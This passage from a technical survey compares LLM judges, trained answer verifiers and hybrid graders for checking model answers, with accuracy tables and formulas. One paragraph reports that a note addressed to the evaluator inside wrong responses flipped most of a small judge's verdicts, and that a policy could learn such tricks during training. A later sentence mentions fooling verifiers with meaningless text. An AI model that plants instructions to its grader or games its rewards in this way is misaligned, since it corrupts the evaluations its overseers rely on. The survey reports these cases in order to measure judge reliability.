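Suppose a judge rates four responses to the question about the draining tank from 1 to 10 (the scores are invented). A full, correct solution gets 9. The correct answer alone, "150 minutes", gets 6 because it has no explanation. A clear solution with a slip in the last line, which makes its final answer wrong, gets 7, and an off-topic reply gets 2. No pass mark separates the right answers from the wrong ones, because the score mixes correctness with clarity and completeness. A pass mark of 7 accepts the solution with the slip and rejects the bare correct answer, a pass mark of 6 accepts both, and a pass mark of 8 rejects both.

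Asking the model to score only accuracy doesn't fully solve this, because learning to reproduce ratings doesn't particularly train a model to distinguish a 6 from a 7, even if the pass mark falls between them.

The scale may also measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues tested Prometheus with a prompt whose rubric scored "logical and effective reasoning" from 1 to 5. A response that reaches the right answer because two mistakes cancel out should pass under their definition of grading, but it deserves a low score on that rubric.

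A pass mark that suits one judge may not suit another. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a study of how varied models' outputs are, counted an output as valid if a judge's scores for grammar, meaning and overall quality passed a threshold of 9. Under this rule, Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts matched human labels on 80.9% of 100 outputs, but GPT-5.4's verdicts agreed with Qwen's only 73.4% of the time. Some of the disagreement came from the task itself, since the human annotators also disagreed at times (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76).

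### The judges that Chen and colleagues tested

To compare graders, Chen and colleagues collected responses from 19 models. Their test set has 6,122 responses, and their "generalisation" set has 6,468 more from datasets they did not use to train their own verifier. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, and then people labelled every response in both sets. All the judges saw the question, the response and the reference answer.

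| Judge | Output | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, generalisation set | F1, generalisation mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-33B | score, 1–10 | 51.8% | 46.0% | 20.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | score, 1–10 | 68.1% | 71.4% | 9.9% |
| Prometheus-7B | score, 1–5 | 75.1% | 74.4% | 49.1% |
| CompassJudger-14B | verdict | 51.4% | 51.2% | 27.6% |
| CompassJudger-32B | verdict | 91.7% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | verdict | 96.4% | 96.2% | 87.9% |

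JudgeLM-33B's result needs a baseline. The published figures don't include the share of test responses that were correct, but F1 and accuracy together imply it. If *e* is the share of wrong verdicts, then the correct responses that a judge accepts, as a share of all responses, are:

F1 × *e* / (2 × (1 − F1))

For GPT-4o on the test set, this is 0.9625 × 0.0361 / (2 × 0.0375) ≈ 0.46. GPT-4o may also have rejected a few correct responses, so between 46% and 50% of the responses were correct. A program that rejected everything would have been 50–54% accurate, and JudgeLM-33B did no better.

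The table doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the prompts differed too. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus received prompts based on their developers' templates. GPT-4o and CompassJudger received a prompt with explicit grading rules, such as comparing the final answer when a response revises an earlier one, and accepting either the letter or the text of a multiple-choice option. These instructions were not enough on their own, since CompassJudger-14B received the same ones as the 32B version and was about as accurate as a judge that rejects every answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the 32B version's success mainly to its underlying general model, not to its training as a judge.

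GPT-4o's F1 fell from 95.3% on the test set's mathematics to 87.9% on the generalisation set's unfamiliar mathematics, mostly because fewer of the responses there were correct. Its accuracy fell by only one point, from 95.8% to 94.8%. The formula above implies that GPT-4o correctly accepted about 42% of the responses in the test set's mathematics but only 19% in the generalisation set's. With so few correct responses, F1 would have fallen to about 90% even with the same error rate.

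Asking GPT-4o to reason before its verdict made little difference to its accuracy, which rose by 0.6 points on the test set and fell by 0.3 points on the generalisation set. It also raised the cost of grading the test set from $13.09 to $20.15.

These results support criticism of models trained to score quality, but not of general models given a reference answer, since GPT-4o misjudged fewer than 4% of the responses in each set. GPT-4o helped label the data, which may have favoured it slightly.

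### The case for general judges

Chandak and colleagues make the strongest case for using a general language model as the grader. They argue that benchmarks should drop multiple-choice options, let models answer freely, and have a recent general model compare each answer with the reference answer.

They measured agreement with *Scott's pi*, which differs from Cohen's kappa only in calculating chance agreement from the average of the two graders' acceptance rates. In the invented table in the first section, people called 60% of responses correct and the grader accepted 50%, so the average is 55%. Chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and pi is (0.86 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.72, almost the same as kappa.

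The first test used the hardest problems in MATH, with verdicts from the rule-based Math-Verify as the truth.

| Grader | Reference answer | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | yes | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | yes | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the questions | – | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer agreed with the ground truth far better than a model almost 400 times its size that didn't have the reference. However, a rule can already grade these questions, so the result doesn't show that a judge can handle the answers on which rules fail.

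Researchers tested general language models as judges on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two sets of difficult questions from many subjects, with the answer options removed. People graded responses from four models by hand, using web search and calculators, and spent more than a minute on each on average. Given the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and Qwen3-4B came close. The rankings of the tested models were much the same with all three graders, and the researchers found no sign that a grader favoured its own answers.

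The conclusion applies to a selected set of questions. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options or have several valid answers, so the researchers kept only those that both annotators considered specific and uniquely answerable. This filter removed more than half of the questions and skewed the rest toward science and mathematics. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could get past the grader by giving vague answers or lists of guesses.

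Other recent studies report slightly lower agreement. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma-4-12B with human grading on 93 answers about recordings and found agreement on 89 (96%). At least two of the four disagreements came from faulty labels, including a reference that listed only one of the two properties named in the recording. The judge was also sensitive to its prompt. An instruction not to reward long answers lowered agreement from 92% to 89%, because the judge began using length as evidence instead of checking the fact.

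Agreement with human graders tends to fall when a judge chooses among more than two grades. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted responses from four leading models into three grades and matched human annotators 90–93% of the time (kappa 0.82–0.88). It gave all four models the top grade slightly more often than people did, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, but ranked the models in the same order.

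### When the judge overrides the reference

High agreement doesn't prove that a judge uses the reference, because a judge that can already answer the question can reach the right verdict without it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges false references to test whether they relied on the reference or on their own answer.

The researchers took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a different one. In the *random swap*, the new reference was an answer of the same type taken from another question (a person for a person, a number for a number). In the *plausible swap*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote one sentence stating the original answer and one stating the swapped answer.

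One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell. This gives four cases:

| | Response: Shere Khan | Response: Bing Russell |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference: Shere Khan** | accept | reject |
| **Reference: Bing Russell** | reject | accept |

The verdicts in the bottom row are odd if read as statements about the book, but a grader has to treat the reference as true. Thirteen judges graded all four kinds of case. The table shows their results for random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last two columns cover only the cases with a swapped reference.

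| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Matching answers accepted | Non-matching answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |

GPT-4o's score of 49.8% is near chance, but the last two columns show that it rejected most responses of both kinds, as if an answer had to be true as well as match the reference. Qwen2.5-72B more often relied on its own knowledge, accepting 77% of the true answers that contradicted the reference. The small Qwen3 reasoning model accepted nearly everything.

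Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to what the judges learned in training, and a control experiment supports this. Accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference was the judge's own answer to the question, so the judges could follow the instructions when these didn't conflict with what they had learned. The failures were also worse when the new reference was a famous person, and milder for facts that change quickly, which a model is probably less certain about.

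Changes to the prompt helped GPT-4o only a little. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the fall on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason first increased the fall to 66.2 points, because it could then identify the reference as false in its reasoning. With plausible swaps, reasoning reduced the fall from 22.0 points to 17.8.

Lee and colleagues conclude from these results that the vulnerability "persists with increased model capacity" and reflects a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their GPT-5 results contradict the broad version of this claim. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on any dataset, with either kind of swap. Their evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes in the same family. On questions from Google searches, for example, Qwen2.5-32B lost 30.4 points and the 7B version lost 23.7. This supports the narrower claim that more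 parameters alone don't solve the problem.

Training a model to reason seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ, while the reasoning version of the same size lost 13.8. Size still helped among the reasoning versions, since the 4B one lost 40.0. GPT-5 also reasons before it answers and fits this pattern, but OpenAI changed many other things between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

In ordinary grading, this failure can occur only when the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge, which is uncommon if the references are sound. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, which was of this kind. The question, "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", was garbled, and the reference answered one reading of it. The response answered a more obvious reading, and the judge accepted it based on its own knowledge.

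The failure matters more when references are out of date, deliberately fictional or wrong. A judge that overrides a wrong reference may be factually correct, but its verdicts no longer measure agreement with the reference. Readers of the score also can't tell which standard applied to which question. The judge would be more useful if it followed the reference and reported the conflict separately, so that someone could correct the benchmark.

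### Grading without a reference

A judge without a reference answer has to decide for itself what counts as correct. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) model the judge as silently working out its own answer and accepting the response if the two match. This is a different group from the one that built xVerify.

Let *c* be the chance that the judge's own answer is right, and *k* the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct response whenever its own answer is right, so its recall is *c*. It accepts a wrong response only if it has made the same mistake. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the *k* − 1 wrong answers, this happens with probability:

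false-positive rate = (1 − *c*) / (*k* − 1)

A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions accepts 60% of correct responses and 0.4 / 3 ≈ 13% of wrong ones. If it solves only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, it accepts 25% of each and its verdicts carry no information.

The researchers tested this by measuring each judge's *AUC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct response higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, AUC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2. On research-level mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and its AUC as a judge was 0.49. On factual questions, it solved 57% and its AUC was 0.74.

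That second figure was higher, at 0.86, before the researchers limited comparisons to responses to the same question. Easy questions get more correct responses, so when comparisons span different questions, a judge can beat chance by scoring easy questions highly without reading the responses.

When answers are free text, the number of possible answers is enormous, so the formula predicts almost no false positives, yet in practice they are common. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, more than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made when grading without a reference answer were false positives. Gupta and Joshi also found that model-based graders usually lean towards accepting answers. Real judges probably don't solve the question independently, because they have already read a confident answer to it. They may also share misconceptions with the model they grade, which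 Chen, Wei and colleagues acknowledge would raise the false-positive rate.

Shared mistakes also limit panels of judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. In a standard formula for correlated votes, *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges would be equivalent to two if ρ were about 0.44.

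If how well a judge grades depends on how well it solves problems, grading without a reference should improve as models do. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) compared judges on questions from JudgeBench. The judges had to pick the correct one of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 93.1%. Without its reasoning, GPT-5.6 fell to 84.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Choosing between two responses is easier than judging one alone because the judge knows that exactly one is correct, but error rates of 5–7% are still low for grading without a reference.

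Subramanian also had GPT-5.6 write a short reference answer for each question and gave it to 14 *decision models*, cheap models that return probabilities for fixed options without writing any text. Eleven then scored 90–93%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The weakest rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. One capable model can therefore write references that let many cheaper models compare answers instead of verifying them independently, although any mistake in a reference passes to all of them.

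### A test with computed answers

No judge can grade some questions without a reference answer. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) studied 755 such questions about perovskite solar cells in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of cells across many published experiments. A program computed each reference answer from a database of 45,441 device records, so the answers didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

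Six systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, answered the questions. One relied on what the model had learned in training, four searched the literature in different ways, and one could also query the database. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Three judges graded every answer twice, once with the reference and a rule for how close a number had to be, and once with only the question and the answer.

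| Judge | Reference | Agreement with truth | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 99.4% | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 84.9% | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 88.4% | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 55.2% | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 85.0% | 0.62 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 49.2% | 0.11 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

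Opus was almost perfect when it was given the reference answer. Without the reference, its agreement was 84.9%, only about 5 points above the 79.6% it would have reached by rejecting every answer. A small open model with the reference did about as well as one of the strongest models without it.

Qwen3-8B's errors are more serious than its 85.0% agreement suggests, because most of the answers it graded were wrong. Of every 1,000 answers, about 204 were correct, and it accepted 189 of those. It also accepted 135 (17%) of the 796 wrong ones, so about 42% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though it had the reference answer. By contrast, small models graded almost as well as humans in the study by Chandak and colleagues. Applying a numerical tolerance is probably harder for a small model than recognising a paraphrase. Both Qwen judges also ran in a compressed form, which may have reduced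 their accuracy.

In a third condition, the judges received the passages that the systems had retrieved, but no reference. This barely helped Opus, whose kappa was 0.58. Eight passages can't reveal the median of hundreds of experiments. Its average score looked excellent, since it reported that 20.8% of answers were correct when the truth was 20.4%. But it had rejected 33.2% of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel:

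0.204 × (1 − 0.332) + 0.796 × 0.089 ≈ 0.207

An evaluator who checked only the average would have thought the judge reliable.

The errors also changed which system appeared to be best. With the reference, Opus ranked all six systems correctly (Kendall's tau of 1.00). Without it, tau was 0.73, and Opus marked 66.4% of the answers from the system with database access as correct, instead of 52.6%. It accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, perhaps because a precise figure from a database looks trustworthy even if the query was wrong.

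Without references, both Qwen judges gave the top rank to the worst system, which had no search and answered only 4.2% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Their rankings barely correlated with the true one, with a tau of 0.07 for Qwen3-14B and 0.20 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-14B was grading answers from its own model, so shared mistakes may explain part of its result.

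These questions are close to the worst case for grading without a reference, because no model could have memorised the answers or worked them out from the question. They test how judges grade when they can't solve the problem, whereas the strongest judges can now solve most of the problems in JudgeBench.

### Which judges are unreliable

Premise 2 of the argument for trained verifiers was that general judges are unreliable when they must make a strict true-or-false decision. This fairly described judges built to score quality, but not GPT-4o when it was given a reference answer, even in early 2025. In tests by Chen and colleagues, xVerify's lead over GPT-4o was small.

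Whether current general models are reliable judges depends mainly on whether they have a reference answer. Any judge is unreliable if it has no reference and can't answer the question itself. The strongest general models are reliable when given a sound reference and a clear rule. The reliability of small models with a reference depends on the task, since they match short factual answers well but made many errors on the solar-cell questions. Older models and some small ones also fail when the reference contradicts what they learned in training.

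All of these error rates come from responses that weren't written to deceive the judge. Subramanian tested wrong responses with an added note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct verdicts and 77.3% of those of Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model. A policy can learn such tricks by itself during training, so a judge accurate enough for a benchmark may still be unsafe as a source of rewards.

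## Models trained to check answer equivalence

A strong general judge with a reference answer grades reliably, but every response costs money to grade, and small general models make more mistakes. Trained verifiers are an attempt to get accurate verdicts from small models. The main example is xVerify, which Chen and colleagues built to support their argument for such models.

### Training xVerify

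Chen and colleagues collected 191,600 responses from 19 models answering questions from 24 datasets. They used eight kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included worked examples, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or fixed the wording of the last sentence. Each question required a multiple-choice option, a mathematical expression, a short text or a category, such as whether a product review is positive.

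The researchers selected 36,941 of these responses for training, less than half of the total. The selected responses came from 15 of the models and answered questions from 17 of the datasets. The researchers kept the other seven datasets for the generalisation set, which also includes responses from the four remaining models.

GPT-4o labelled each training response twice, with different prompts. People then labelled the harder mathematics problems and the responses on which the two labels differed, while the other training labels came from GPT-4o alone.

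The researchers next rewrote some of the examples to add variety:

- In multiple-choice questions, they replaced the option letters with Arabic or Roman numerals, and added or removed wrong options.
- In mathematics, GPT-4o wrote three to five equivalent forms of an answer. For 2700, these included 2.7 × 10³ and "Two thousand seven hundred".
- In the sentence that states the answer, they combined 20 phrasings, 18 ways of marking the answer (such as a box) and 5 kinds of separator.

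This brought the training set to 43,204 examples. The prompt for rewriting a model's answer in equivalent forms gave GPT-4o the answer but not the question. If the question asked for a factorisation, GPT-4o could expand the brackets, leaving an equal expression that no longer answers the question. Any such example still labelled "correct" would train the verifier to ignore the requested form.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 14 open models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in one pass through the data. They used *QLoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged, stores them in compressed form, and trains a small correction to them. Leaving out a scaling factor, a weight matrix *W* becomes

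*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow and *A* is short and wide. Here *B* had 8 columns and *A* had 8 rows. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, which makes fine-tuning much cheaper.

Each input contains a few grading rules, the question, the whole response and the reference answer. It ends with "Judgement:", and the model learns to continue with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

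xVerify therefore doesn't follow the steps in its developers' formal definition of grading, with its extraction function and three kinds of comparison. The fine-tuned model contains no algebra software and no similarity threshold. It reads the whole input and predicts a verdict. The definition is a specification of which verdicts are right, and only testing can show how often the model meets it. Predicting the verdict directly lets xVerify use the question and tolerate broken LaTeX. But a wrong verdict comes with no explanation, and nothing guarantees that xVerify will accept two expressions that algebra software can easily show to be equal.

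### Accuracy and cost

The table compares five of the 14 xVerify models with GPT-4o, which graded without writing out any reasoning. The last column shows the average time to grade 200 responses.

| Grader | Test set | Generalisation set | Mathematics in generalisation set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 40 s |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 97.3% | 96.2% | 94.2% | 64 s |
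| xVerify, 7 billion | 97.5% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 67 s |
| xVerify, 14 billion | 97.2% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 71 s |
| xVerify, 32 billion | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 91 s |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 94.8% | – |

The 7-billion-parameter model did best on the test set, making about 68 fewer errors than GPT-4o on 6,122 responses. The 14-billion-parameter model did best on the generalisation set, making about 217 errors on 6,468 responses, compared with about 247 for GPT-4o.

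The difference of 30 errors could be partly luck. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of responses that exactly one of the two graders got wrong. That number is at most 217 + 247 = 464, so the standard error is at most about 22. Picking the best of 14 models on the same data also tends to make that model look more accurate than it is.

The smallest model scored within a point of GPT-4o on the generalisation set overall, but almost three points lower on the set's mathematics questions. The larger models lost less accuracy on unfamiliar questions. A verifier this small may therefore be good enough when the answers resemble its training data, but is riskier for a new mathematics benchmark.

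Grading 800 responses with GPT-4o cost $1.48, or $1.85 per thousand. The 7-billion-parameter xVerify took a third of a second per response on one graphics processor (GPU). Chen and colleagues didn't give a dollar figure for this, but if a GPU rents for $2 an hour, a thousand verdicts cost about 18 cents, a tenth as much as with GPT-4o. Much of xVerify's speed comes from its short output. Auto-J-13B, which writes a critique before its score, took 40 times as long as the xVerify model of similar size.

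The saving is only a few dollars for a benchmark with a few thousand questions, but it matters much more in reinforcement learning. One training run by Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 responses at each of 700 steps, or 5.7 million in total. Grading them all with GPT-4o at the same rate would have cost about $10,600. These are 2025 prices, and the saving would be smaller against a cheaper general judge.

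### Problems with the comparison

GPT-4o produced most of the training labels, so xVerify may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. If both labelling passes made the same error on a history question, nobody corrected it. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes xVerify as a way to *distil* GPT-4o, which means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour.

xVerify did better than GPT-4o on the test set, where people checked every label, even though it may have learned mainly from GPT-4o. One possible reason is that xVerify learned the annotators' conventions. Suppose option B is "12", the correct answer, and a response ends with "B) 15". The annotators had to mark this wrong, because their guidelines gave the text of an option precedence over its letter. GPT-4o's instructions were to accept a response that clearly indicated either the letter or the text,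 so it could follow them and still disagree with the label. xVerify received the same written rule as GPT-4o, but it could learn the annotators' practice from its training labels. Adding a sentence with the annotators' rule to GPT-4o's prompt might have removed part of its deficit.

The guidelines also required "strict string matching" for short answers such as names, places and dates. Taken literally, this rule would reject "FBI" when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". GPT-4o's labelling prompts required agreement in meaning instead. It isn't clear how strictly the annotators applied their rule, but xVerify's accuracy of about 97% on short answers is weak evidence that it handles aliases well.

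Chen and colleagues also applied the same rewriting methods to the training, test and generalisation sets, so xVerify was tested on kinds of rewrite it had been trained on. These methods produced about 15% of the test set and 17% of the generalisation set.

The comparison with rule-based graders is even less fair, because it includes questions that some of those graders were not designed to grade. Math-Verify, for example, has an F1 of 82.6% on the test set's mathematics questions but 45.6% overall, since the overall figure also includes multiple-choice questions (5.9%) and classification (0%).

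The overall accuracies are not comparable with each other because they are calculated differently. OpenCompass and the DeepSeek-Math rules both handle only multiple-choice and mathematical questions. OpenCompass's overall accuracy of 79.6% covers only those two types, while the 52.5% for the DeepSeek-Math rules also includes short-answer and classification questions, all counted as errors. Without those questions, the accuracy of the DeepSeek-Math rules would be 80.5%.

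On the test set's mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter xVerify was 96.4% accurate and Math-Verify was 86.7% accurate. This fairer comparison still supports using a trained verifier, but the margin is about 10 points, compared with 32 in the overall column.

### Recovering answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues tested several verifiers, including xVerify, on the mathematical answers that the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had produced and Math-Verify had not accepted. These are the hardest cases for a rule-based grader, and a developer who already uses rules needs a model only for them.

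One of the other verifiers was *general-verifier*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the General-Reasoner project that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The table's first two columns of figures cover only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. The last two give recall on all the model's answers, first with the verifier alone and then with Math-Verify run before it. All figures are averages over four mathematics datasets.

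| Model | Precision, rejected answers | Recall, rejected answers | Recall alone | Recall after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

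About 17% of the rejected answers were correct. Among 1,000 rejected answers, the 3-billion-parameter xVerify would recover about 133 of the 170 correct ones and wrongly accept about 15 others. The 7-billion-parameter model, which was not trained as a verifier, would recover only 87 and wrongly accept about 17.

Part of this advantage comes from the set-up. Huang and colleagues gave the trained verifiers the question and both answers, but gave the untrained models only the answers, to stop them from overthinking. The untrained models therefore had no information showing that "45" meant degrees. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, which may favour xVerify because it learned from GPT-4o.

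xVerify may also have benefited from seeing similar questions in training. The 3-billion-parameter version recovered 92% of the wrongly rejected answers on MATH, one of its training datasets, but 65% on DeepScaleR and 71% on Skywork-OR1.

Precision would be lower for a weaker model's answers. The figures for general-verifier imply that it accepts about 2% of the wrong answers that reach it. In the earlier invented example, only 2% of the weaker model's rejected answers were correct. With the same error rates, general-verifier's precision on those answers would be about 0.47, so more than half of the answers it "recovered" would be wrong.

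### Hybrid graders

The last column of the table shows the results of hybrid graders, in which the model grades only the answers that the rules reject. If the rules accept a share *R* of the correct answers, and the model accepts a share *V* of the correct answers that the rules reject, then

hybrid recall = *R* + (1 − *R*) × *V*

Math-Verify's average recall on these datasets was 0.93. With general-verifier as the second grader, the formula gives 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.86 ≈ 0.99, which matches the measured value. A second grader that recovers only half of the correct answers Math-Verify rejects would raise recall to about 0.96.

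The rules also prevent some of the model's mistakes in a hybrid grader. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted only 76% of correct answers when it graded everything itself. Huang and colleagues suggest that small reasoning models can overthink easy comparisons. When Math-Verify checks answers first, most easy comparisons never reach the model, and the hybrid accepts 96% of correct answers.

The models added few false positives in this test, and every hybrid in the table had an average precision of at least 0.98.

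Li and colleagues recommend a different combination, in which a lenient general model grades first and a strict trained verifier checks the answers it accepts. This removes some false positives but loses every correct answer that either model rejects. If one model accepts 94% of correct answers and the other 85%, and their errors are independent, the combination accepts about 80% of them. Rules with almost no false positives are better suited to the earlier design, while a lenient judge may need this one.

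Xu and colleagues trained TinyV to be the second stage of a hybrid verifier. They started with the answers that Prime Verifier had rejected in their audit and the verdicts of the two language models that had regraded them. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote more answers that a rule might wrongly reject, and language models labelled those too. This produced 638,000 examples. The researchers used 159,000 of them, half correct and half incorrect, to fine-tune a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output "True" or "False".

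TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the boxed answer, but not the rest of the response, so it can't recover an answer that extraction missed. Because TinyV is small and runs only after a rejection, it added 6% to the time of each training step. Xu and colleagues assess it mainly by how well models learn with it, not by its precision and recall.

TinyV learned a lenient definition of equivalence from its labellers, whereas xVerify's annotators had stricter rules. Two trained verifiers can therefore give different verdicts on the same answer even when each correctly applies the standard it learned. An evaluator can change a general judge's rule by rewriting the prompt, but a small verifier may keep following the rule in its training labels.

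### Giving a verdict directly or reasoning first

xVerify and TinyV give a verdict immediately. Huang and colleagues call such verifiers *discriminative*, and those that reason before the verdict *generative*. The names can mislead, because xVerify also generates text, but only the verdict.

Reasoning lets a small model work through calculations. To compare 45° with π/4, the DeepSeek model wrote out the conversion, 45 × π/180 = π/4, and correctly accepted the answer. A direct verifier must recognise the match without writing intermediate steps. This may be why general-verifier recovered more of the rejected answers than the 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which is twice its size. The two models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

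Huang and colleagues trained their own reasoning verifier. A large model wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o graded them. A small DeepSeek reasoning model then tried to grade the same responses. The researchers discarded its duplicates and every attempt that disagreed with GPT-4o. They then fine-tuned the small model on its own reasoning from the remaining attempts, about 20,000 in all.

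On the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, this model's recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 after training, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The trained version also received the question, so training may not explain the whole gain. The trained version did no better than the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify, which has a third as many parameters and writes no reasoning.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that writes an analysis before its verdict, whereas the original gives its verdict directly. Models trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.7 hours with the reasoning version and 18.7 hours with the direct one. The extra reasoning wasn't worth the time for comparing short mathematical answers. Direct verifiers were also harder to fool with meaningless text, which matters most when their verdicts are used as rewards.

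### Training on disputed cases

Most responses are easy to grade, so a random sample teaches a verifier little about the hard ones. Liu and colleagues tried to concentrate on the hard ones when they built CompassVerifier. They collected more than 1.3 million responses by over 50 models to questions from 15 datasets, then filtered them in stages:

1. Three Qwen2.5 models graded each response without reasoning, with Math-Verify as an additional grader on mathematics. The researchers discarded the responses on which all the graders agreed.
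2. DeepSeek-V3 graded the rest several times, with different prompts. Responses that always received the same verdict went into the training pool.
3. People labelled the responses that were still in dispute, and most of the valuable cases went into a test set called VerifierBench.

The filter relies on agreement, but models can agree on a wrong answer. If the Qwen models all made the same mistake, stage 1 discarded an example that the verifier needed for training. If DeepSeek-V3 made the same mistake with every prompt, stage 2 turned it into a training label. To find such errors, experts checked 5,000 labelled examples and recorded why graders had failed. The researchers grouped these reasons into more than 20 categories and used the categories to write templates for new training examples.

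One reported error pattern is accepting an unsimplified answer when the question asks for a simplified one. Another concerns questions with several valid answers. If the reference lists all of them but the question asks for only one, a response that gives any one of them should pass.

Liu and colleagues also added equivalent formulas and reworded prompts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote one to three variants of each reference answer, and a symbolic algebra program checked that each variant was equal to the original.

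CompassVerifier can return "invalid" as well as "correct" or "incorrect". It uses this label for truncated responses, endless repetition and refusals, and for questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. A benchmark may still have to score invalid responses as incorrect, but a high share of them would give an evaluator reason to check the length limit or the questions before blaming the model's reasoning.

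VerifierBench leaves out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers where it is unclear how much rounding to allow. A high score on it therefore doesn't show that a verifier can settle the rounding cases on which written grading rules differ.

### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two research groups independently tested trained verifiers against general models, and both called their benchmark VerifyBench. The one by Li and colleagues consists of QwQ-32B's long responses to university-level and competition questions in science and mathematics. All graders received the prompt designed for xVerify. The table shows results for graders that read the full response. Their own output was limited to either 8 tokens, enough only for a verdict, or about 4,000.

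| Grader | Output limit | Accuracy | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 8 billion | 8 | 90.0% | 85.5% | about 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 83.5% | 93.7% | about 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 85.3% | 83.6% | about 13% |
| general-verifier | 4,000 | 79.0% | 93.0% | about 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,000 | 91.1% | 93.7% | about 11% |

The last column follows from the other figures. If a share *s* of the responses is correct (45% here), then

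wrong answers accepted = [(1 − accuracy) − *s* × (1 − recall)] / (1 − *s*)

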